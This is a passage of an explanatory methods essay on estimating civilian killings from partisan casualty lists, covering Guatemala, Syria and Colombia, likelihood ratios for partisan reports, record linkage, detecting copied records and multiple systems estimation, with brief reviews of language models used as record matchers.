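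Where a witness had identified the perpetrator, all three projects blamed the state for between 94 and 98 per cent of killings. Ball tested whether they had looked harder for the state's victims than for the guerrillas'. If they had, a smaller share of the guerrillas' victims should appear on more than one list. The share was 12.4 per cent for the state's victims and 8.8 per cent for the guerrillas'. The 3.6-point difference was just within the 3.8-point margin of error, and Ball concluded that the projects had covered both groups about equally.

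That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A difference so close to the margin may be real, and overlaps reveal little about families who would not speak to any of the three projects. But a very large number of deaths would have to be missing to change the finding that the state killed far more people than the guerrillas did. Ball estimated 114,769 killings by the state and 5,567 by the guerrillas. The guerrillas would have to have killed about 28,700 people, five times his estimate, to account for even 20 per cent of the total.

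A source's interests don't predict all its mistakes. *Making the Case* (Ball, Spirer and Spirer, 2000) describes an error in the Church's database in Guatemala. Staff coded the victims of a massacre only as massacre victims, even when the killers had also raped or tortured them. The army committed the most massacres, so the statistics understated its share of rape and torture. This made the army look slightly better, even though the project had set out to give victims a voice.

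The Church's interview form asked whether the witness had been present and how the witness knew who was responsible, which gave later researchers some basis for assessing the testimony. The coalition's database kept every analyst's decision, so that others could trace a statistic back to the original testimony. HRDAG's *Guatemala CIIDH Data* includes a warning that the coalition's public files are "convenience sample data" and do not represent the conflict statistically. When the commission asked the state's defence and interior ministries for plans, orders and reports, it received almost nothing, and officials said that they did not document their daily business, according to Harper's Magazine (2007). But the National Police had left an archive, which statisticians later analysed for a court case.

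When nobody can check individual records, an analyst can still ask how many would have to be false to change the answer. Ball did this for the 2013 genocide trial of Efraín Ríos Montt, Guatemala's military ruler in 1982 and 1983. He discarded up to half of the records that appeared on only one list, as if someone had invented them. The estimated killing rate among the Maya of the Ixil area was still far higher than among their neighbours. HRDAG's *Collecting and Protecting Human Rights Data in Guatemala (1991-2013)* notes that he also had a fourth list by then, from the government's own compensation programme. That list needs its own description because the state as a whole might prefer a low count, but a family applying for compensation gains by having a death accepted.

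### How much a partisan report should change a belief

These descriptions matter because they suggest how likely a source was to make a particular report. The weight of a report is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the event happened) ÷ P(report, if it did not)

P stands for probability. The reader multiplies the odds they gave the event beforehand by the ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the report is no evidence either way.

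Suppose that, in an invented war, we want to know whether an army's troops killed a certain farmer. The chance that the army admits the killing is 0.1 if it happened and 0.001 if it did not. The chance that the enemy alleges it is 0.8 if it happened and 0.1 if it did not. A denial counts as silence. The last column shows how likely a reader should think the killing is after each report, starting from 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4.

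| Report | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army admits it | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 96% |
| Army is silent | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 18% |
| Enemy alleges it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Enemy is silent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 5% |

The army's admission is the strongest evidence in the table, even though the army conceals nine killings in ten, because it almost never admits to something it did not do. Lawyers call this an admission against interest. The enemy's allegation is weaker but still more than triples the reader's belief. The army's silence barely changes that belief, since the army would probably be silent whether or not the killing had happened. The enemy's silence lowers it much more, because the enemy would probably have spoken up if the killing had happened.

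That last point holds only if the enemy would have heard about the killing. If it has few contacts in the farmer's district, its chances of making the allegation might fall to 0.1 if the allegation is true and 0.0125 if it is false. An allegation would still have a ratio of 8, but silence would have a ratio of 0.91, making it as weak as evidence as the army's silence. The silence of Guatemala's newspapers in 1982 was similarly weak evidence.

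An admission is strong evidence only when it goes against the source's own interests. After Ríos Montt took power in a coup in March 1982, the Guatemalan army often acknowledged the excesses of earlier governments while asking villagers to be loyal to a "new" army. Blaming a predecessor was useful to the new command, so it might have exaggerated. The army also claimed that things had improved, and that claim has to be assessed separately. Ball and colleagues found that the monthly rate of killings and disappearances rose under Ríos Montt. A better example of an admission against interest is the 61 killings in the coalition's interviews that it attributed to the guerrillas. These deserve particular credence because the coalition's sympathies lay far from the army.

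In many disputed cases, one side alleges a killing and the other says nothing or denies it. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 8 × 0.90, gives 7.2 and a belief of 64 per cent. We can multiply the ratios only if the two reports are independent once we know whether the killing happened. If two newspapers print the same allegation from the same spokesman, their reports are not independent, so we cannot multiply 8 by 8 to get a ratio of 64.

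An analyst has to estimate these probabilities for real sources. The chance that a source reports a real killing can be estimated by checking its reports against killings that exhumations or courts later confirmed, though those may be the easier cases to report. The chance of a false allegation is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of killings that did not happen, so it is safer to try a range of values. If the enemy's false-allegation rate is between 0.05 and 0.2, its ratio is between 16 and 4, and the reader's belief is between 80 and 50 per cent. An answer that depends on the exact rate should be cautious.

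### When opposed parties reveal the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who all want to influence the decision. In their model, these people know the facts and may withhold them or be vague, but they can't lie, because the decision-maker can check whatever they assert.

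Under those rules, even one interested party may be enough. Suppose an army has killed 40 civilians and wants the number to look small. If it says "fewer than 100", a sceptical reader will assume 99, so the army does better to prove that the number is 40. An army that had killed 99 would gain nothing by being precise. The reader can therefore assume the worst when the army is vague or silent, provided they know what it wants and what it could have proved.

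A less sophisticated reader, who takes statements at face value, needs parties with opposed interests. If 40 people died, the enemy gains by proving it when the reader is about to accept a count of 10, and the army gains by proving it when the reader is about to accept 100. The reader will reach the truth as long as, for every wrong answer, some party prefers the right one and can prove it.

In this model silence counts heavily against a party, whereas in the example of the farmer the army's silence meant almost nothing. The difference depends on whether an innocent party could prove its innocence. An army usually can't prove that it didn't kill a particular man, so it stays silent whether it is innocent or guilty. When it could easily clear itself, for instance by releasing a patrol log it is known to keep, its refusal is much stronger evidence of guilt.

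The model's conditions often don't hold for war records, because many claims can't be checked at the time and parties do lie. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* more realistically assumes that how hard it is to produce evidence depends on what the party actually did. By that reasoning, a list with names, dates and identity numbers deserves more weight than a claimed total, because it is harder to fake.

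Relying on opposed sources can also fail. When killing in Guatemala peaked, no effective human rights group was operating inside the country, so nobody there could contradict the government. The later projects did not oppose one another on the main question either. The Church and the coalition drew on different communities, but both relied on survivors, and their agreement about the state's guilt is weaker evidence than the same statement from the army would have been. Peru's lists come closer to being opposed sources, because they favoured victims of different perpetrators.

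A reader may also not know a party's interests. In the late 1970s, Guatemala's police chief said he was concerned about the murders of opposition leaders while he controlled the Secret Anticommunist Army, the death squad committing them. Anyone who didn't know about that connection would have taken the police for a third party.

### Why simple rules fail

Discarding every source with an interest in the answer would lose too much evidence. In Guatemala, it would leave only the truth commission's list and remove about 22,700 killings that only the Church or the coalition had recorded, nearly half of those documented. Researchers could then no longer estimate unrecorded deaths from overlaps, which takes at least two lists. They would also lose admissions against interest, which only an interested party can make. A newspaper with no stake in the war might be kept and still have missed almost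 every rural killing.

Another rule is to split the difference. During El Salvador's civil war, apologists for the government said that no more than 20,000 people had died, while some activists said 100,000 or more, according to *Civilian killings and disappearances during civil war in El Salvador (1980‒1992)* (Hoover Green and Ball, 2019). The midpoint is 60,000. If the activists had said 200,000, it would have risen to 110,000 without anyone recording another death. The rule therefore rewards whichever side exaggerates more, and its result is close to the truth only by luck.

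Averaging two sources' counts can give a number that the records rule out. Guatemala's newspapers reported 31 rural killings in 1982, while the coalition's database has 18,000. The midpoint is about 9,000, half of what the coalition had already documented. Questions of responsibility often have no midpoint. Either security forces shot Amir-Hesam Khodayari-Fard, as his father said, or they did not, and a model that gives the two accounts equal weight has not assessed the evidence for either.

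## Match the records and find the copies

Two lists support each other only if they describe the same deaths and their compilers learned of those deaths separately. To check this, analysts first decide which records refer to the same person, a step called record linkage. Then they look for signs that the compilers of one list copied records from the other. An AI system that answers questions about a war has to do the same with news reports. GPT-3.5 gave wrong tolls for airstrikes, probably because it matched figures to the wrong strikes.

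HRDAG has published the most detailed account of linking casualty lists, from its work on Syria. Price, Gohdes and Ball (2014), in *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic*, combined lists from four human rights groups and the Syrian government. They began with 318,910 records that gave the victim's name and the date and place of death, and found that these described 191,369 different killings. They left out another 51,953 records, 14 per cent of the total, because each lacked at least one of those details and nobody could tell whether another record covered the same death. Of the killings on the four groups' lists, 60 per cent appeared on only one list and fewer than 3 per cent on all four, although one group's records stopped a year early.

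### Clean the fields and choose which pairs to compare

Cleaning makes the lists comparable. In the Syrian data, some entries in the "age" column were years of birth, so the team subtracted them from the year of death to get the age. One group might give a neighbourhood and another only a governorate (roughly a province), so the team converted every location to a governorate. When a record didn't give the governorate of death, they sometimes assumed it was the governorate of birth. This guess can create a false agreement between two records, so it helps to keep the original value beside the cleaned one.

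The next step is blocking, which means choosing which pairs of records to compare. In *Technical Memo for Amnesty International Report on Deaths in Detention*, a later study of deaths in Syrian prisons, Price, Gohdes and Ball (2016) had 413,954 records, which make about 85 billion pairs. They compared a pair only if it met at least one of about thirty rules. One rule accepted any two records with the same sex, date and location, even if the names differed. Another accepted records with the same location and similar names, even if the dates differed. Two records of the same death could therefore still be compared if one had a misspelt name or a wrong date.

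The rules left 44 million pairs, about one in 1,900. They excluded only 0.4 per cent of the pairs that human reviewers had identified as matches. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers had found those matches among records that looked alike.

### Score each pair

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way to score a pair in 1969. A version of it called Splink, which Germany's statistics office uses, still generally does best in comparisons of linkage methods, according to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026). The method gives each field a weight:

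weight if the field agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)

weight if the field differs = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

Here m is the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they describe different people. Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the measure we used earlier to weigh partisan reports, so adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

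Suppose one list has Mohammed al-Ahmad, aged 27, who died in Homs on 14 August, and another has Muhammad al-Ahmad, aged 29, who died in Homs on 15 August. Data cleaning has already standardized the two spellings of Mohammed. The probabilities below are invented.

| Field | m | u | Result | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | 0.9 | 0.05 | Agrees | 18 | 4.17 |
| Family name | 0.9 | 0.005 | Agrees | 180 | 7.49 |
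| Governorate | 0.95 | 0.15 | Agrees | 6.3 | 2.66 |
| Date of death | 0.7 | 0.002 | Differs | 0.30 | −1.73 |
| Age | 0.6 | 0.03 | Differs | 0.41 | −1.28 |
| Total | | | | about 2,500 | 11.31 |

The family name counts for much more than the governorate because two strangers seldom share it. Most compared pairs are not matches, so even a ratio of 2,500 leaves doubt. If only one in every 1,000 pairs is a true match, the odds that this pair matches are about 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 72 per cent. Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs. The computer accepts pairs that score above the higher one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest, probably including this pair, to a human reviewer.

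The result depends heavily on how the analyst treats near misses. The table counts a date one day out the same as a date a year out. Suppose instead that "one day apart" is its own category, which occurs in 15 per cent of true matches and 0.4 per cent of other pairs. Its ratio is then 37.5 instead of 0.30, and the probability of a match rises from 72 to 99.7 per cent.

The formula also assumes that fields agree or differ independently, which is often untrue in a war. Suppose two brothers, aged 27 and 29, die in the same shelling. Their family name, governorate and date of death agree, and only their given names and ages differ. With the probabilities in the table, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance that the two records describe one man. It treats the shared name, place and date as three separate coincidences, but relatives usually live in the same place and are often killed in the same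 attack.

Analysts commonly set the weights in one of two ways. According to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), widely used programs such as Splink fit them to the data by expectation-maximization. The program estimates which pairs match, calculates the weights that best fit that estimate, and repeats until the weights settle. The other way is to learn from pairs that people have labelled. HRDAG's reviewers labelled more than 556,000 Syrian pairs for the 2016 study. The team used most of them to train a model that combined 32 comparisons between records, so it could learn that a shared family name and date are weaker evidence of a match when the given names differ.

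The model missed 14 per cent of the matches that reviewers had made among pairs held back for testing. The reviewers had rejected 10 per cent of the matches it declared. The team had left easy non-matches out of the test, so the error rates on ordinary pairs should be lower. Reviewers also disagreed with each other on 4 to 5 per cent of the pairs that two of them examined.

### Turn pairs into people

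Matched pairs still have to be combined into groups. If record A matches B, and B matches C, then all three should refer to one person, even if A and C look different, so one false match can join the records of two people. To limit such errors, Price and colleagues first joined every pair with even a modest chance of matching, then split the resulting groups so that the records in each closely resembled one another.

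The team then merged each group into a single record, keeping the most common value where entries disagreed and breaking ties at random. This works well for errors such as a mistyped age. But for a disputed fact, such as who fired, it would favor a press release copied by three lists over witness accounts collected for two others. A record meant for training or testing an AI system should keep every version of a disputed fact, with the source of each.

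### What linkage errors do to the total

Suppose one list names 1,000 victims, another names 800, and 400 people are on both. If the lists are independent, the two-list formula used earlier for Guatemala's Ixil area gives 1,000 × 800 ÷ 400, or 2,000 deaths. The table shows how mistakes about only 40 people change the estimate.

| Linkage | Overlap | Different people named | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
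| Correct | 400 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Misses 40 matches | 360 | 1,440 | 2,222 |
| Makes 40 false matches | 440 | 1,360 | 1,818 |

Missed matches raise the estimate by shrinking the apparent overlap, while false matches lower the estimate. Either mistake changes the count of named people by 3 per cent but the estimate by around 10 per cent. Errors within a single list work in the same direction, since an unnoticed duplicate makes the list look longer. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues point out that with three or more lists, the effect depends on the statistical model.

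Missed matches and false matches can cancel out in the total and still distort comparisons between groups. If the program mostly misses matches among Kurdish names, which people may spell in several ways, and mostly makes false matches among common Arabic names, it will overestimate the number of Kurdish dead and underestimate the number of Arab dead.

Bayesian linkage carries this uncertainty into the final estimate. A program generates many possible sets of links, with the more probable ones appearing more often, and the analyst estimates the total from each set. If a quarter of the sets in the example have an overlap of 360, half have 400 and a quarter have 440, the estimates average about 2,010, and uncertainty about the links alone makes them range from 1,818 to 2,222.

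Analysts can estimate the links and the total together in one model, but then they must rerun the whole calculation for every method of estimating the total. Mauricio Sadinle's "linkage-averaging" separates the stages, so analysts can reuse the same sets of links. Neither approach helps if the linkage model matches too readily, because all its sets will contain too many matches. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues warn that including every source of uncertainty may make some estimates too vague to use.

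Dasanaike (2026) complains in *EnsembleLink* that most researchers link their records with ad hoc rules and then ignore the possible errors. HRDAG's 2016 study estimated that 13,409 to 18,713 people died in Syrian detention. That range allowed for missing information about which victims were prisoners, but not for possible linking errors, because the team used a single set of links.

### Language models as matchers

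*Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) compares three ways to use language models in matching programs. A bi-encoder turns each record into its own list of numbers, which it can store and compare quickly. A cross-encoder reads two records together and scores them. A generative model, such as the one behind a chatbot, also reads both records and then writes its decision. Dasanaike's EnsembleLink uses pre-trained language models and needs no labelled examples. On tests that included personal names, it did as well as or better than methods that need many. That could save a small human rights group a lot of reviewing.

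The largest public test of record matching uses sanctions lists, which share some problems with casualty lists, including aliases, missing fields and several alphabets. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) contains 755,540 pairs of records, most of which analysts had judged by hand. Each program's score is its F1, which combines the share of its matches that were right with the share of true matches it found. GPT-4o scored 99.0 per cent, an open model small enough to run locally scored 98.2, and the rule-based program the analysts had been using scored 91.3. A program that answered "match" every time would have scored 87, so these scores make all the programs look better than they are.

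The programs also made different kinds of error. The rule-based program wrongly matched 14 per cent of all pairs and missed hardly any true matches. For example, it gave a score of 0.98 to two men on a Pakistani list, both named Khalid Mehmood, who had different fathers and identity numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly matched fewer than 1 per cent of pairs but missed true matches in 6 per cent. In a casualty study, the rule-based program's errors would lower the estimated total and Claude's would raise it, so F1 alone is a poor guide to which matcher to use.

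The language models had the most trouble with names in different alphabets and with dates or identity numbers that were off by one. The instructions may have contributed by telling the models to look for conflicts between records.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, found that newer models still made such mistakes when the instructions warned against them. Three open models compared invented bank customers with people on sanctions lists, under a written policy that small date discrepancies were not conflicts. They wrongly cleared 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of the customers who were on the lists. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made nearly all its errors on small date discrepancies. Gemma 4 31B mostly treated typing errors and reordered words as different names. Qwen3.8 Flash Next usually described the name and date as compatible and then cleared the customer anyway, so anyone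 reading only its explanation would have missed the error.

Huyut suggests using ordinary code to compare the dates and the model only to judge names, but did not test this combination. It would not fix the largest loss, which occurred in the initial search for possible matches (blocking), because a matcher can't link records that this search misses. The search found every customer whose name matched the list exactly but only 69 per cent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Adding a language model that compares names by their numerical representations raised this to 74 per cent.

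Neither study used casualty records, which rarely include identity numbers and often describe relatives who died together. Before relying on a model, a casualty project should test it on pairs of records from its own lists and count missed and false matches separately for each language and community.

### How HRDAG noticed copying in Syria

Even perfect linkage doesn't show whether two groups found a death separately or one copied it from the other. HRDAG could investigate this in Syria because it received several versions of each list over the years. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues report that the overlap between two lists sometimes grew sharply from one version to the next. The newly shared records were missing from the earlier version of one list and exactly matched the other list's records. One of the groups then told HRDAG that it copied records the others had published.

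This was reasonable for a group that wanted a complete list of the dead, and Manrique-Vallier and colleagues say that copying was uncommon in the projects they have worked on. But it can seriously distort an estimate. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the compilers of the shorter list copy 200 names from the longer one. Both lists now have 1,000 names, 600 people are on both, and the estimate falls from 2,000 deaths to 1,667. The copying also makes 200 deaths look better confirmed than they are. The pooled list still names the same 1,400 people, so copying doesn't harm a simple count if the copied records are true and the linkage finds them.

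### Shared errors reveal copying

Most analysts have only one version of each source, but they can still look for copying by checking whether sources share unusual errors. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to a teacher marking a multiple-choice test. Two good pupils will share many right answers without cheating, but if they share the same unusual wrong answers, the teacher has reason to suspect copying.

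Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that each detail, such as a date of death, has one true value and n equally likely wrong ones. If two independent sources are each right with probability A, then:

P(both give the true value) = A²

P(both give the same wrong value) = (1 − A)² ÷ n

If one source copies a fraction c of its values from the other and finds the rest itself, the probabilities become:

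P(both give the true value) = cA + (1 − c)A²

P(both give the same wrong value) = c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)² ÷ n

In this example, two sources are each right 80 per cent of the time, there are 50 possible wrong values, and the copying rate is 80 per cent.

| On one detail, the two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 0.0008 | 0.160 | 200 |
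| Different values | 0.359 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

A shared error is 200 times more likely if one list copied the other, while a shared correct detail is only 1.2 times more likely. A disagreement is five times less likely. If two lists agree on eight details out of ten and all eight are right, the combined ratio is 1.2⁸ × 0.2², or 0.17, which counts against copying. If six are right and two are the same mistakes, the ratio is about 4,800. Measuring similarity alone would miss this difference, because the lists agree on eight details in both cases.

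Analysts don't know in advance which values are wrong, so Dong and colleagues repeat three steps until the results stop changing. They estimate which sources copy which others, choose the most probable values while giving copied votes less weight, and update their estimate of each source's accuracy. If a source almost certainly copies, and copies 80 per cent of its values, it keeps about a fifth of a vote because it may have found some values itself.

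The researchers tested this by using listings from 877 online bookshops to work out who wrote 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. The most common answer was right for 71 per cent of these. Allowing for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79 per cent, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83 per cent, and allowing for both raised it to 87 per cent. A vote among only the ten shops that others copied most was right for just 58 per cent, so being copied often was not evidence that a shop was accurate.

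### Where copy detection fails

Copying is hard to detect when both sources are accurate. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, a shared true value is only 1.008 times more likely under copying than if the sources were independent, and a hundred such matches only about double the odds of copying. Accurate sources also make few errors that could reveal copying. Copying from a good source does little harm when only the right value matters, but it still distorts an estimate that depends on the overlap between lists.

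Copy detection is also much weaker on the facts that the parties dispute most. If only two armies were fighting, there may be only one wrong answer to who killed someone, whereas a date can be wrong in fifty ways. With n = 1 in the formulas, a shared error is only about four times as likely under copying as without it, rather than 200 times. Even the factor of four assumes that honest sources make mistakes at random. Two officials of the same government may blame the enemy for the same reason, without either copying the other. So analysts should look for copying in details that nobody has a motive to change, such as a misspelt village or a burial date entered as the date of death.

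A third source can create the same pattern. If two groups both take names from one hospital register, they will share its errors even if neither has seen the other's list. The overlap is still misleading, but it would be wrong to remove one group's records as copies of the other's. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes methods for detecting such common origins and copying through intermediaries. These methods build on estimates of who copied whom directly, so mistakes in those estimates can carry through to the final result.

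The calculation can also start from false values. Dong and colleagues warn that a source with many copies can dominate the first round of voting, so that its errors are treated as true. The copies then look independent because they seem to share only true values. This is a serious danger when a government controls most of the press. Deaths established by exhumations or court cases could provide a check, since Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers improves such methods.

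The dates on which sources change their records give separate evidence of copying, and HRDAG relied on them for its discovery in Syria. Two sources that make the same unusual changes at about the same time probably depend on each other. But Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that a slow independent investigator can look like a copier, and that a copier can be mistaken for an independent source if it updates only occasionally. They also describe dependent sources that always disagree. For example, if a ministry denies whatever the enemy alleges, its denials depend on the enemy's statements and not on what happened.

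Provenance is better evidence than any of these inferences. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues consider it ideal for analysts to know where each record came from, so they can remove the copies before estimating anything. Without that information, analysts would have to model the copying itself, using strong assumptions that they can't test with the data. On the web, a link, a credit to a news agency or a repost can show where a claim came from. Li and colleagues describe a system for Twitter that used records of who followed and reposted whom instead of inferring copying from similar messages. Analysts still need to look for shared errors when a source hides where it got a claim, as an interested party may have good reason to do.

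## Estimate the deaths on no list

Once analysts have matched the records and removed duplicates, they know how many victims each combination of lists shares. Multiple systems estimation (MSE) uses those overlaps to estimate how many deaths nobody recorded. The method began as a way to count animals. In 1896, C. G. J. Petersen used it to estimate how many young plaice entered the Limfjord, in Denmark, from the sea (Hjort, 2026, *Counting the uncounted*).

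### Two lists

Suppose list A names 600 people killed in a war, list B names 500, and 150 people are on both. List A therefore includes 30 per cent of the people on list B. If being on list B makes no difference to someone's chance of being on list A, then list A should also include about 30 per cent of all the dead. Since 600 is 30 per cent of 2,000, the estimate is 2,000 deaths. In general:

N = (A × B) ÷ overlap

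N is the estimated total, and A and B are the lengths of the two lists. Together the lists name 950 different people, so an estimated 1,050 people are on neither.

This estimate depends on two assumptions that usually fail in war. The first is independence, which means that a victim's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether they are on the other. The second is homogeneity, which means that every victim is equally likely to appear on a given list.

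Copying violates the assumption that the lists are independent. If the compilers of list B take 150 more names from list A, list B grows to 650 names and the overlap to 300. The estimate falls to 600 × 650 ÷ 300, or 1,300.

Partisan recording violates the homogeneity assumption, which is that every death has the same chance of appearing on a given list. For example, two communities might each lose 1,000 people. List A includes 50 per cent of the first community's dead and 10 per cent of the second's, and in list B these percentages are reversed.

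| | True deaths | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Second community | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Both together | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 100 | 3,600 |

The combined estimate is 80 per cent too high, even though neither project copied anything or recorded a false death. People on list B come mostly from the second community, which list A largely misses. List A therefore includes only 17 per cent of the people on list B, compared with 30 per cent of all the dead. An analyst who assumes that list A includes 17 per cent of all the dead will think it missed far more people than it did.

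If both lists had favoured the first community, the error would have gone the other way. They would have shared 260 people, and the estimate would have been 1,385. So it matters whether two partisan sources lean the same way or in opposite directions, and we can calculate by how much:

estimate ÷ truth = (average chance of being on A × average chance of being on B) ÷ average chance of being on both

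For the two communities, this is 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05, or 1.8. The ratio is 1 whenever the two chances are unrelated across victims, so neither list has to be a fair sample of the dead. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues imagine one organisation that mostly records people who lived near its headquarters and another that mostly records older people. Both lists are badly unrepresentative, but the two-list estimate is still sound if age is unrelated to distance from the headquarters.

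Two lists are also enough when they name nearly all the same people, though few wars leave such complete records. Researchers used a two-list estimate for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, because their sources overlapped almost completely. HRDAG explains that any links between the sources could then make little difference to the total.

### Estimate each group separately

Estimating each community's deaths separately, which is called stratification, gives 1,000 for each and the correct total of 2,000. HRDAG often stratifies by region, period, perpetrator or some characteristic of the victims. The lists then have to be independent only within each group, not across the whole country. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, call this conditional independence.

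Stratification works only if the analyst knows which characteristic matters and the records include it. In the example, an analyst who divided the victims by age instead of community would still get about 3,600. If the perpetrator is missing from many records, an analyst who divides by perpetrator must either leave those records out or guess, and both can bias the result.

Estimates for small groups are also unstable, because they depend on few matches. If two lists for one district have 40 and 30 names and share three people, the estimate is 400 deaths. With two matches it would be 600, and with four it would be 300. Dividing the country more finely makes the victims in each group more alike but leaves fewer matches in each group.

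Researchers may also be tempted to redraw the groups after seeing the results. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues compare this to trying different analyses until one gives a publishable answer. In one of their studies, two members of the team ran the calculations and withheld the results from the third, who proposed the groups from outside knowledge of the conflict. This safeguard was only partial because the team still used the data to decide which regions to subdivide.

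Newer methods avoid fixed groups by estimating each person's chance of being on a list from several characteristics, such as age, sex and place. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) extends this approach to records that lack some of the characteristics, and applies it to the lists from Gaza discussed later. These methods make better use of small numbers of records, but they can't correct for a political loyalty that nobody recorded.

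### Add a third list

An analyst with only two lists has to assume that they are independent, but a third list makes it possible to estimate some of the dependence between them. In Colombia, for example, people who reported killings to non-governmental organisations tended to distrust the government, and those who reported to the government tended to distrust the organisations, which reduced the overlap between their lists. The vice-president's office also included some of the police's homicide records in its own list, which increased the overlap between those two. A single correction could not have fixed both problems, which Lum, Price and Banks describe in an overview quoted in the online tutorial *Multiple systems estimation*.

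With three lists, there are seven combinations in which a recorded victim can appear. Analysts label each with three digits, using 1 for a list that includes the person and 0 for one that doesn't. So n110 is the number of people on lists 1 and 2 but not on list 3. Here is an invented example:

| Found on | Label | People |
|---|---|---|
| All three lists | n111 | 20 |
| Lists 1 and 2 only | n110 | 60 |
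| Lists 1 and 3 only | n101 | 50 |
| Lists 2 and 3 only | n011 | 40 |
| List 1 only | n100 | 300 |
| List 2 only | n010 | 250 |
| List 3 only | n001 | 200 |
| No list | n000 | ? |

The lists name 920 different people. To estimate the missing number, analysts often use a log-linear model, which builds the logarithm of each count from a sum of terms. One term sets the general level, three reflect the length of each list, and three more reflect the link between each pair of lists. An eighth term would allow for a special link among all three lists, but seven counts can't determine eight terms. The standard solution is to set the eighth term to zero, which leads to this formula:

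n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) ÷ (n110 × n101 × n011)

With the numbers in the table, the estimate of deaths on no list is (20 × 300 × 250 × 200) ÷ (60 × 50 × 40), or 2,500. Adding the 920 recorded deaths gives an estimated total of 3,420.

### The assumption behind the 2,500

Setting the eighth term to zero is the identifying assumption, which connects recorded deaths to unrecorded ones. For three lists, it means that the link between lists 1 and 2 must be equally strong among people who are on list 3 and people who are not (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021, *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*).

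We can check the 2,500 by measuring that link as a ratio of odds. We start with the people on list 3. Of those also on list 2, 20 are on list 1 and 40 are not, so the odds of being on list 1 are 0.5. Of those not on list 2, 50 are on list 1 and 200 are not, so the odds are 0.25. The odds of being on list 1 are therefore twice as high for people on list 2.

Of the people who are on list 2 but not list 3, 60 are on list 1 and 250 are not, so the odds of being on list 1 are 0.24. Of the people on neither list 2 nor list 3, we know only that 300 are on list 1. If being on list 2 also doubles the odds among people who are not on list 3, the odds for this second group are 0.12, which gives an estimate of 300 ÷ 0.12 = 2,500 deaths on no list.

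The doubling among people on list 3 is something we can observe. Nobody can observe whether it also holds for everyone else, because that depends on the number we are trying to find. Other assumptions lead to very different totals from the same seven counts:

| Assumption | On no list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three lists are independent | 1,094 | 2,014 |
| Lists 1 and 2 are independent among people not on list 3 | 1,250 | 2,170 |
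| The link between lists 1 and 2 is equally strong on and off list 3 | 2,500 | 3,420 |
| The link is twice as strong off list 3 | 5,000 | 5,920 |

The last three assumptions fit the seven counts perfectly, so we can't use the counts to tell which is right. The second comes from a method in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024). It concerns only people whom the other lists missed, which can make it easier to judge from what is known about the projects. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that an analyst who can't justify any assumption for a particular set of lists should not publish an estimate. An AI system that repeats the figure of 3,420 should therefore also give the assumption behind it.

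Guatemala's real lists show how much the estimate can depend on this choice. Hjort gives the counts for the three projects described earlier, which have 393 people in common. With these national counts, the standard formula gives about 347,000 killings on no list and 395,000 in all, three times Ball's estimate of 132,000. Hjort's preferred model gives 127,314. It comes within about 50 people of every count, so it fits almost as well as the standard formula, which matches the counts exactly.

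The two totals differ mainly because of how they account for the 393 people on all three lists, which is more than independent lists would produce. Hjort allows for a special link among all three lists. The standard formula assumes there is no such link, so it attributes the overlap to strong links between pairs of lists, which imply a huge number of people missing from every list. The overlap is probably large because all three projects worked intensively in some areas and hardly at all in others. If so, national totals mix very different groups of victims, and analysts should estimate each region separately before using the formula.

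Hjort's estimate also depends on assumptions. He chose the best-fitting of 28 possible models with two adjustments, and his range of 124,341 to 130,415 doesn't include the uncertainty from that choice.

### Choose a model or average several

Analysts can leave out the links between some pairs of lists. This makes the estimate less sensitive to chance, which matters when the counts are small. In the invented example, the estimate of 2,500 has a 95 per cent range of roughly 1,250 to 5,000 from chance alone, much of it because only 20 people are on all three lists.

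HRDAG has often used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms, to choose among models. In the invented example, BIC would choose the model with three independent lists and a total of 2,014. That model predicts 12 people on all three lists instead of 20, but the difference is too small to justify three more terms. The true total could still be 3,420, because a link between lists that is too weak to detect reliably among 920 recorded people can greatly change the estimate of unrecorded deaths.

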